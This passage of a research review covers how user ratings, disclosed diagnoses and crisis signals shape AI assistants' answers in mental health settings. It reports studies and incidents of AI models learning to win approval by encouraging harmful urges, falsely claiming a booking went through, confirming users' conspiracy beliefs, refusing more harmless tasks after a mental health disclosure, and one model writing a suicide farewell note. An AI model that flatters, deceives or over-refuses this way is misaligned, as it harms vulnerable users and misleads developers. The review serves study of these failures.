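Developers should also record whom they turned away and why, in line with the advice of Díaz and colleagues to document how annotators were selected. When a developer filters ratings after collecting them, an auditor can put them back and see what changes. This isn't possible for people excluded by a screening questionnaire, because they never gave any ratings.

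## Controlled experiments on models: vulnerable raters and disclosed diagnoses

Researchers can use simulated raters to measure how much one group's ratings affect a model. They train the same model several times, change who rates it each time, and compare the results. Other experiments keep the training the same and change one fact the model has about the user, such as a diagnosis. The training experiments give developers reason to distrust some positive ratings, and the disclosure experiments show what can go wrong when a model treats a diagnosis as a warning.

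### Approval from susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to get thumbs-up ratings from users played by other language models. In one set of conversations, a user told a chatbot therapist about a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or being violent, and then rated the reply. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

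Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, whereas the other users were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

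A simplified case shows why so few people are enough. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sensible advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sensible advice gets 98 thumbs-up clicks, and encouraging everyone gets two. A chatbot that can tell the users apart can get all 100. The two extra clicks would barely change the average a developer sees, but they are the only improvement training could still make.

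Approval from users who weren't gullible could also be misleading. In another task, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave worse feedback when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the chatbot could still become harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. Adding ordinary safety training data improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little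 to protect the therapy users, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

Those tests were unreliable in any case. With 2% of users gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original for sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour. Its written reasoning was also unreliable, since when the researchers let it reason before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

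The experiment used a small model and simulated users, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 suggests that feedback from real users can push a model in a similar direction, although that update flattered users in general. The experiment is better evidence of what training on approval can do than of how often it does so.

The gameable users differed from the others in personality and in how they rated answers, so the experiment doesn't support screening by diagnosis. But it suggests that telling the model about a diagnosis could be dangerous. The effect depended on the chatbot having some sign of who was gameable, and it persisted even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. If people in manic episodes tended to reward encouragement, the word "bipolar" in Ruth's notes might become such a sign, and training could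 teach the assistant to give transfer guides to people with her diagnosis.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

The problem remains even when the model isn't told which users want validation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to be an empathetic listener. Another model played the users and scored how each one felt at the end of a conversation, and that score was the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers hid this from the model being trained and varied the share of such users from none to half.

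The researchers tested the results on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. They counted how often the model told a poster that they were not in the wrong without naming anything the poster had done wrong.

Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters and 61% of the others. Training without any validation-seekers hardly changed the rate for at-fault posters, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking the model to say directly if they were in the wrong protected posters only slightly, as their endorsement rate rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for posters who didn't ask.

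The model might have lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have started endorsing people more readily. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with a measure from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H and F are the shares of not-at-fault and at-fault posters, respectively, whom the model endorses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A larger d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better. Before training, d′ was 0.28 − (−0.41), or 0.69. The researchers' estimates imply that if half of the users were validation-seekers, the model would endorse roughly 79% of the not-at-fault posters and 50% of the at-fault ones, for a d′ of about 0.81. It would distinguish the groups at least as well as before while endorsing many more people in both.

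The theory of hidden context would predict this, since a model that can't tell its users apart has to serve their average. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the result was closer to that of Williams and colleagues. The model endorsed at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. Stating the goal therefore concentrated unwarranted agreement on the people who sought it, instead of spreading it over everyone as hiding the goal had. With the goal stated or hidden, the model's endorsements tracked fault no better than before training.

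Leaving out the validation-seekers prevented the problem, which is the most direct experimental support so far for discounting some people's feedback. But the researchers could identify these users from their written profiles. A developer would have to guess which users want validation, and a diagnosis would not show this.

Replacing the users' reactions with an outside rating helped only a little. A separate AI model rated whole conversations without knowing what the users wanted, but it could still see how pleased they were. Validation-seekers still raised the endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 when the users' own reactions were used. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the mix of users or adding some who reward being challenged. Adding users is the more attractive remedy because it excludes nobody. Some of the people with bipolar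 disorder who endorsed self-binding directives might be excellent raters for this purpose, since they have already said they want others to contradict them at times.

The experiment used one main model and one family of simulated users, and a Reddit vote is a crude test of who was at fault. Five of six usable empathy-trained models released by other teams were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. This gives the result some outside support, though the models in each pair also differed in other ways.

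### One sentence about mental health

A developer worried by these results might make an assistant more careful with anyone who seems vulnerable. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested how models respond to a user who mentions a mental health condition. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. Each of the 176 harmless tasks had a malicious counterpart.

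Every model received each task in three versions. One had only the instructions. Another began with a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and occasionally travels. The last had the same biography with one more sentence: "I have a mental health condition." The four models that refused more harmless tasks after the biography and disclosure, by more than about a percentage point, were these:

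| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |

Opus 4.5 refused 49 tasks with no biography, 67 with a biography, and 81 when the biography included a mental health disclosure. The biography alone therefore accounted for 18 of the 32 extra refusals, and the disclosure for the other 14. The biography described a project coordinator who likes movies and contained nothing alarming, so any personal detail seems to have made this model more cautious.

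A change of 14 would be unlikely to occur by chance in a single test, but Yildirim tested eight models, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a change by chance. After correction for this, the change was not statistically significant. Adding the disclosure to the biography had no statistically significant effect in any other model either. The combined effect of the biography and the disclosure was significant for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

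The extra caution brought Opus 4.5 almost no benefit on the malicious tasks, since it already refused 94.3% of them without a biography and refused 95.5% with the disclosure. DeepSeek 3.2 did better. The biography and disclosure together raised its refusals of malicious tasks from 47.7% to 61.9%, while it refused practically no harmless tasks in any version. A model can evidently become more careful about harmful requests without refusing ordinary ones.

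Yildirim also tested three of the models with biographies that disclosed a chronic health condition or a physical disability instead. Neither disclosure had a consistent effect. On harmless tasks, DeepSeek 3.2 and Sonnet 4.5 completed slightly less after the mental health disclosure than after the plain biography, and showed no reliable drop after the other two disclosures. This hints that the models treat mental health differently, but when Yildirim directly compared how much harmless work they completed after each disclosure, only one of the six comparisons was significant. The three models did not include Opus 4.5, which had reacted most strongly.

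Stigma is one possible cause. The models may also have treated the sentence as a sign that the user was vulnerable, or a safety filter may have reacted to the words "mental health". The added text may also have distracted the models from the task. Yildirim does not claim to know which explanation is right.

There is separate evidence that models can reason in stigmatising ways. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, described fictional people with psychiatric symptoms to eight models and asked questions such as how willing they would be to have the person marry into the family. Clinical psychologists helped classify the reasoning, which contained much more stigma than the final answers did. One model accepted a woman with depression because her condition was treatable, as if a chronic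 illness would have been a reason to reject her. Other reasoning relied on the assumption that people were incompetent or unreliable because of their condition. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, and a question about marriage differs greatly from a request for help with a task.

Newer models have replaced the ones Yildirim tested, so the percentages don't describe current assistants. The design is still useful because a developer can easily repeat it on every new model. Such a result for Opus 4.5 would matter to Ruth, who mentioned her diagnosis in March to get better answers and might have had more of her ordinary requests refused because of it. She could stop mentioning it, but then the assistant wouldn't know about it when she asked whether a new drug was safe for her.

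### Labelling a message as suicidal

Some disclosures do need a different kind of answer. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts about suicide or self-harm, including 1,504 from r/SuicideWatch. The models saw each post alone, with labels describing what it expressed, with a protocol for responding, or with both. The protocol, which the researchers had developed with clinicians, told the models to acknowledge what the person had said, ask about immediate safety and help them find support.

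Another AI model checked every answer for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The researchers counted an answer as risky if it had at least one fault. They also recorded whether the answering model engaged with the person at all. When given only the post, most models nearly always engaged, but Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did not engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset.

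The labels reduced refusals in the models that refused most, but they did not reliably make the answers safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed to engage with 12.9% of the Reddit posts when the posts had no label and 1.2% when they had one. Its share of risky answers to the same posts rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models also gave significantly more risky answers when the Reddit posts were labelled, and none gave significantly fewer.

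On a set of posts from X, labels made Gemma-3-27B less likely to overlook distress, but the share of its answers containing inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Across the datasets, such errors included referrals to irrelevant or unreliable support services and unnecessary advice to escalate. For example, someone who writes that he sometimes thinks about death might get a phone number for a service that can't help him.

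The protocol worked much better. Without labels, it significantly reduced risky answers in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and it reduced refusals among the models that refused most. Adding the labels made little further difference. The models had mainly lacked guidance on how to respond, which a label alone does not provide.

These results depend on an AI judge and a checklist adapted from the team's earlier work. The protocol instructs models to acknowledge distress and the checklist penalises overlooking it, so answers written under the protocol would be expected to score well. This overlap can't explain all of the improvement, because the protocol also cut the rate of inaccurate information in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the Reddit posts from 15.6% to 1.5%. But Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show whether a suicidal person would find an answer supportive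 or be more likely to seek help after reading it.

### The same case from a clinician, a relative and a patient

A model's answer may also depend on whether the person asking is the patient. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 19 mental health cases in three styles: a clinician's brief notes, a relative's plain description, and the patient's hurried, misspelled message. They asked 41 models questions about each version and collected 35,055 answers.

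The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Much of this gap is easy to defend, because clinicians are already professionals. The differences in what the models told people about treatment are harder to justify.

For example, lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked what they would recommend, models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. When asked about medication, they suggested it in 91%, 83% and 79%. The models evidently had the information and often gave it to patients who asked about medication, but patients who have never heard that a drug can treat binge eating have no reason to ask.

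The researchers also had 29 of the models rate treatments from −3 to +3. Twenty of them never suggested lisdexamfetamine to patients in answer to the open question, yet on average these 20 rated it +2.2 for the patient's version of the case and +2.0 for the clinician's. The gap therefore can't be explained by the models rating the drug as less suitable for patients who wrote in themselves.

However, the clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the patient's version named it in only seven. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing information rather than the patient's status. If so, telling the model a diagnosis would have helped patients learn about their options, although the results for Opus 4.5 might suggest the opposite.

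Some caution about lisdexamfetamine is also justified. Flathers and colleagues point out that it carries significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and that loss of control over eating also occurs outside binge-eating disorder. A model could mention the drug and explain what a prescriber would need to rule out. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions, memory and safety filters that consumer products add, so an ordinary user might get a different answer.

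### Physical complaints after a psychiatric diagnosis

Elyn Saks's doctor failed to examine her properly for a brain haemorrhage because she had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Clinicians call this diagnostic overshadowing. *Although I'm mentally ill* (2026) defines it as attributing physical symptoms to an existing psychiatric diagnosis, which delays or prevents a proper physical assessment. Patients in that study said this happened to them after they disclosed a diagnosis. Few experiments have tested whether AI models make the same mistake, and those have been small.

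Achtari, Salihu and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*, asked GPT-4 which of two patients with chest pain was at higher risk. Each pair was a woman and a man whose ages gave them nearly the same chance of having obstructed heart arteries. GPT-4 chose the woman in all five pairs without a psychiatric diagnosis. When the researchers added a diagnosis such as depression or schizophrenia, it chose the man in 14 of 25 pairs.

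GPT-4's answers changed with the diagnosis, but a choice between two people can't show that it took the woman's pain less seriously. It may have raised its estimate of the man's risk instead. The researchers also asked each question only once, so they don't know how much the answers would vary if the same question were repeated. *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk* (Chan and Kwek, 2025) found a different pattern in ChatGPT 4.0 mini, which rated men and women as equally at risk when the question mentioned depression.

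Overshadowing can also lead a clinician to miss one psychiatric problem because of another, for instance by attributing all symptoms to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) because the patient has been through a trauma. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (2025) tested four models for this bias. When they had to choose one diagnosis and treatment, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude always chose correctly, and only Llama made biased choices. The bias was more apparent when the models rated how likely they would be to diagnose PTSD. A test that measures only final choices could therefore miss a bias that would matter when a doctor uses the model's ratings to decide what to investigate.

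There is stronger evidence that models are sensitive to another person's doubts about a patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models clinical notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, changing the wording but not the test results. In one version a patient "still has 10/10 pain", and in another he "is insisting" that it is still a 10. All nine models recommended less intensive care when the notes contained doubting, blaming or insulting language. A single such sentence changed their decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect.

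Letting the models reason for longer only partly reduced the bias, and having them first rewrite the notes in neutral language helped less. This suggests that telling a model to ignore prejudice in the notes would not be a reliable safeguard.

None of these patients had a psychiatric diagnosis as their main condition. The scoring also treated more care as better, which is debatable when the care is a larger dose of an opioid. Some of the rewording changed the facts as well. "Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" is a more serious claim than "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The "is insisting" example avoids this problem because the patient reports the same pain in both versions.

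The finding matters for assistants that keep notes on their users. If an assistant wrote in April that Ruth "claims to be sleeping normally", the note would carry doubt about her report into a later conversation, and she could not respond to it because she had never seen it. "Says she is sleeping seven hours a night" would record the same report without the doubt, and the assistant could compare it with the two hours she mentions in September.

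### Using a diagnosis as an input

The experiments suggest that Ruth's diagnosis is a poor general guide to how much her ratings should count in training and how a model should answer her.

The harm in training came from rewarding the model for bad answers that people approved of. Williams and colleagues produced it without giving anyone a diagnosis, as did Zhang and colleagues. Showing the model who had a diagnosis might increase the harm, because it could learn to treat those people differently in order to please them. Neither team tested this, and it is an inference from how their models used other information about users. Hiding the diagnosis would not be enough, since the model might then become too agreeable with everyone. The developer also has to check the approved answers, whoever approved them, and include raters who value being told that they are wrong.

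In conversation, a diagnosis should change the answer when it bears on the request. If Ruth asks about lisdexamfetamine, the assistant should warn her about its risks in bipolar disorder, which it can do only if it knows she has the condition. Her diagnosis is irrelevant if she asks it to format an expense report. The results of Goel and colleagues suggest that when she needs a more careful response, the assistant also needs guidance on how to give one, because a label can make it more likely to answer without improving the answer.

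Developers can test for both kinds of error by sending a model pairs of requests that differ only in whether the user mentions a diagnosis. The model should refuse harmless tasks at the same rate in both versions, and it should be no more likely to encourage a risky plan when the user mentions the diagnosis.

Ruth's message about her savings would make a good test. Both versions would mention her lack of sleep and the new venture, but only one would have "bipolar" in the notes. In that version, the assistant might reasonably ask whether this feels like the start of an episode. If it gave her neighbour the transfer instructions at once but refused to discuss the venture with Ruth, it would be relying on her diagnosis far more than the evidence allows.

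## Chat logs, user ratings and incidents from deployed assistants

Experiments with simulated users don't show how often real people approve of answers that mislead them. The companies own the records that could settle this, so most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What people brought to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models did the reading. One model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

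- The assistant might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that her relatives are spying on her.
- It might distort her value judgements, for example by declaring her boyfriend "toxic" and telling her to leave him.
- It might distort her actions, for example by writing a message to her sister that she sends word for word.

Severe risks were rare, and the most common kind, a risk to the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

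Claude agreed with things users already suspected far more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. Users then came back with larger suspicions. In some long conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a plot, using language like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and the more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation carried one of the three risks. That is a good reason for an assistant to take more care in such conversations. But the figure does not show how many users had a psychiatric diagnosis or were unable to make a decision, because the category also covers bereavement, abuse, debt and legal trouble. A rating of "moderate" vulnerability can mean acute distress, a major disruption in someone's life, or compromised decision-making, so the widower arranging his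 wife's burial could get the same rating as Ruth in September, although only her capacity is in doubt.

### What they approved of

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't just be that people rate relationship advice more favorably than code.

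In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. Some users had adopted a false belief and acted on it by ending relationships, sending accusations or preparing public announcements, and most of them still held the belief. Others had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and later returned with remarks like "it wasn't me". The first group gave more thumbs-up than average, and the second gave far fewer.

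Part of this contrast arises because the classifier identified adopted beliefs partly from grateful remarks like "you've opened my eyes", and regretted actions partly from expressions of regret. But the contrast still matters to developers, because people who have been misled can't report it until they find out. A thumbs-down from a woman whose AI-written message ended a friendship is unusually good evidence that something went wrong. She is also likely to be upset when she gives it, so a rule that discounted ratings from distressed users would discount this evidence.

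The study can't show that users prefer misleading answers to careful ones, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the researchers looked at every conversation separately, so someone who regretted a message a week later and said so in a new chat would still look satisfied in the old one. The researchers also compared ratings by what happened in the conversation, not by how vulnerable the user was, so the results don't show that vulnerable people are worse judges of an answer.

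The classifier was also imperfect. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones.

The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during 2025, especially from about June. Claude may have become more agreeable, or users may have grown more willing to confide in it. The group of users who rate conversations may also have changed. If a better model makes fewer coding mistakes, programmers have less to complain about, and personal conversations make up more of the ratings. A developer that trains on these ratings may therefore be learning from a different group of people each year without choosing to.

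### Whether a reward model favours the same answers

Developers usually train on more than raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a bad answer, for instance by asking the assistant to confirm a suspicion. They kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce a bad answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each.

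The researchers used the reward model to pick the best answer from groups of increasing size. Picking from a larger group gives the reward model more influence over the result, much as longer training would. The share of winning answers that took over the user's judgement changed little as the groups grew, which suggests that the reward model neither strongly favoured nor strongly disfavoured such answers.

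This is better than one would expect from the click data, but ordinary training of this kind still wouldn't remove the problem. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the test is weak evidence about everyday use. The AI grader was also inconsistent. It sometimes passed one answer and failed another with identical advice because the first included a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained against such a grader might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

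### How the flattering update got through

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case of real users' approval misleading a developer. OpenAI trained the model on users' clicks and also relied on users' approval to decide whether to release it. A small number of users tried the new version, and their clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used it suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

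A trial that measures approval is bad at detecting a model that has learned to win approval. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and could see within two days that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had sometimes made the flattery worse.

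OpenAI promised to let experts' doubts block a release even when trials with users go well. This gives less weight to every user's preferences, because of a problem with the clicks rather than with the people clicking. It also gives more influence to the company's own testers, whom OpenAI describes as experienced model designers using "judgment and taste". They may be good at noticing flattery but miss the problem with a crisis-line number under a recipe. The company also planned an early testing phase for volunteers, which could help if people like Ruth took part.

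### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious trouble:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers only users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. In August 2026, MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, still applied the 0.15% figure to 900 million weekly users, which gives 1.35 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same calculation with OpenAI's 2025 estimate for psychosis or mania gives about 630,000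 people a week with possible signs of either.

OpenAI warns that small changes in method could alter its numbers considerably. The numbers also aren't comparable with Anthropic's figure of one in 300, which is a share of conversations and covers a much broader category.

The estimates also suggest that people with a diagnosis seldom show visible signs of a crisis. Roughly one person in a hundred has bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resemble the public, more than nine in ten users with these diagnoses would show no signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, even if every user who did show signs had one of the diagnoses. Some will be ill without revealing it in a chat, but most are probably in the same position as Ruth in March.

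### Moving a conversation to another model

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had begun to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A user who had chosen GPT-4o and wrote something that suggested a crisis could get the next reply from a different model. This overrides only the user's preference about which model answers, and it depends on what the person has just written, not on their medical history.

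Rerouting will often affect the wrong people because crises are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 0.5% of all others. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 500 in a million messages would contain such signs. The detector would catch 450 of them and flag nearly 5,000 others, so about 11 in 12 rerouted messages would be false alarms. These might come from a nurse asking about a patient or a man quoting a song. OpenAI accepts that useful detection means some false alarms, and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

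A false alarm does the nurse almost no harm if the other model answers just as well. It may do more harm to someone who has finally begun to describe a bad week and notices the replies change in tone. Telling users about the switch would at least let them object, as Ruth can when the assistant puts back text she asked it to leave out.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove the model on 13 February, and users protested again under the name Keep4o.

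Users objected to losing the model for several reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that 27% expressed attachment to the model, such as treating it as a companion. Other users had built their work around it, and one called its sudden disappearance "a huge blow to business". Many objected to having the choice taken away. One compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and says the child doesn't know what it wants. In a larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 5,566, or just under 10%, as about users' rights and AI governance, a theme that included complaints of stigma.

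Some commentators saw the protests mainly as a psychological reaction. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) uses attachment research to interpret them as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions might lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem. The worry is reasonable, because GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, which may partly explain why people preferred it.

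Treating a user's protest as a sign of attachment can make the protest count against her. If she says she wants the old model back, that is taken as attachment, and if she insists, it is taken as stronger attachment. Patients face the same problem when a doctor treats their disagreement as proof that they lack insight. Grief also doesn't make a complaint false. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who had "cried all morning" and another who found that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Anyone could check the second complaint, and the answer would be the same if the first user had made it.

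OpenAI can fairly say that it listened to users, since it brought GPT-4o back in August, acknowledged that some of them preferred its conversational style, and let people adjust the warmth of later models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* reports that OpenAI justified the final withdrawal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers and most users could not choose it. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. Still, a company is entitled to stop offering a product that many people love, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for everyone, whatever their reasons for wanting it.

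There is therefore little evidence that OpenAI dismissed the protesters as unwell. It weighed their wishes against the cost of keeping an old model and decided not to keep it. Attempts to dismiss those wishes as a sign of illness came mostly from others, and nobody has shown that the protesters were more likely than other users to have a psychiatric diagnosis.

### A death after months of conversations

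Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT. According to MPR News, she used it for recipes and job applications, and she also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* reports that the prompt included instructions not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private.

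ChatGPT did not follow these instructions completely. When she said she was having suicidal thoughts, it advised her to see a professional and gave her the 988 crisis line number. But it also kept answering her questions about medication, and after refusing twice, it wrote a farewell note for her parents. Her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, said that the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's request but not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first and asked why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. An assistant could do both without taking any decision away from the user. But once the chatbot had good reason to refuse the note, being asked again gave it no reason to change its answer.

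Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes her daughter would have confided in other people if she hadn't had the chatbot. She may be right, but one case can't establish it, and someone so ashamed of her condition might have told nobody. The conversations also predate many of OpenAI's current safeguards, including an optional one that can alert a person the user has chosen.

Like Ruth in March, Rottenberg wanted an assistant to stop referring her to help. But Ruth was well when she asked, and her request covered only ordinary answers. Applying every such request to every later conversation would work for Ruth's recipes but would be dangerous for Rottenberg.

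### Recognising a crisis and referring someone to help

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October 2026, reported that chatbots were good at noticing distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. The research it describes appears to be a study by the company Scale AI, whose results are less stark than the headline. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and specified what a good reply to each should contain.

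Models left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service, in 35.3% of the conversations in which they fully recognised the crisis. Even the best model did this in 15.9% of the crises it recognised. But in a sample of 200 of these incomplete conversations, the models still offered some route to human help in 94.5%. They offered none in the other 5.5%, which would be about 2% of all the crises that the models recognised. In 18% of the 200, the final reply offered no route, sometimes because the model had mentioned one earlier but did not repeat it.

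Besides referring users to help, an assistant should calm the situation down. The typical model met 46% of the criteria for doing this, compared with 98% of those for not moralising. One model's safety filter seemed to respond to anger more than to suicide risk. The model returned no text in 34.2% of the conversations in which a user grew agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

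Using AI models to rate answers might not correct these omissions. Rein and colleagues showed models one of the models' own replies that had missed a criterion, next to the clinicians' reference reply. The models chose the clinicians' reply only 10.4% of the time, and often produced arguments that leaving out the referral had been right. The researchers don't settle whether the models or the clinicians were right, and style may explain some of the models' choices.

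The scores also have weaknesses, since the users were fictional and clinicians decided what counted as a good reply. Longer replies tended to score higher because they had room for more of the required items. The leading model typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. Reiley thinks her daughter found ChatGPT's advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it came as bullet points.

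## Interviews with users, caregivers and clinicians

Reiley can only guess how ChatGPT's advice came across to her daughter. Researchers have begun asking users, and the relatives and clinicians who worry about them, how such advice comes across. The answers give reasons for people's reactions, which a thumbs-down does not, but they come from small groups of people who chose to talk.

### Being refused

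In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health, including replies that politely changed the subject. They surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 who worked in mental health. Thirteen of the users had encountered a refusal while seeking support. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each.

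One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, although he could manage a couple when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt that the chatbot was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. He also felt treated like a child, since he already knew he could call a doctor.

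Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT told her, "I can't break curses for you." She hadn't asked it to, and its offer to talk about fiction instead insulted her. A third said that blunt refusals made her feel ashamed, but she preferred them to gentle changes of subject because she at least knew that something she had said had triggered the refusal.

The first two wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. The man suggested that it say what it thought he was asking and check whether that was right. He accepted that some people try to trick chatbots, and a question won't stop a good liar. But a question would have cleared up the remark about the drink in one more message.

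One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT refused to continue and told him to seek help, but later said it "did the right thing". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The woman who preferred blunt refusals feared that calling the 988 crisis line could bring the police to her door, so the same advice would have been much less useful to her. His later approval also doesn't show that the refusal was necessary, because nobody knows what he would have done if ChatGPT had given him the same advice and kept talking.

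### Why clinicians favour caution

Tang and colleagues showed both groups examples of refusals. The professionals rated them slightly more helpful than the users did (4.07 versus 3.64 out of 7), but with so few raters and such varied answers, the difference could easily be due to chance. The examples came mostly from news reports and Reddit, where people tend to post about bad experiences.

The professionals interviewed generally supported referring people to human care. One cited the principle "do no harm" and thought it best to defer to a professional, since nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's reply. Another said AI can't observe a person's mood as someone in the same room can.

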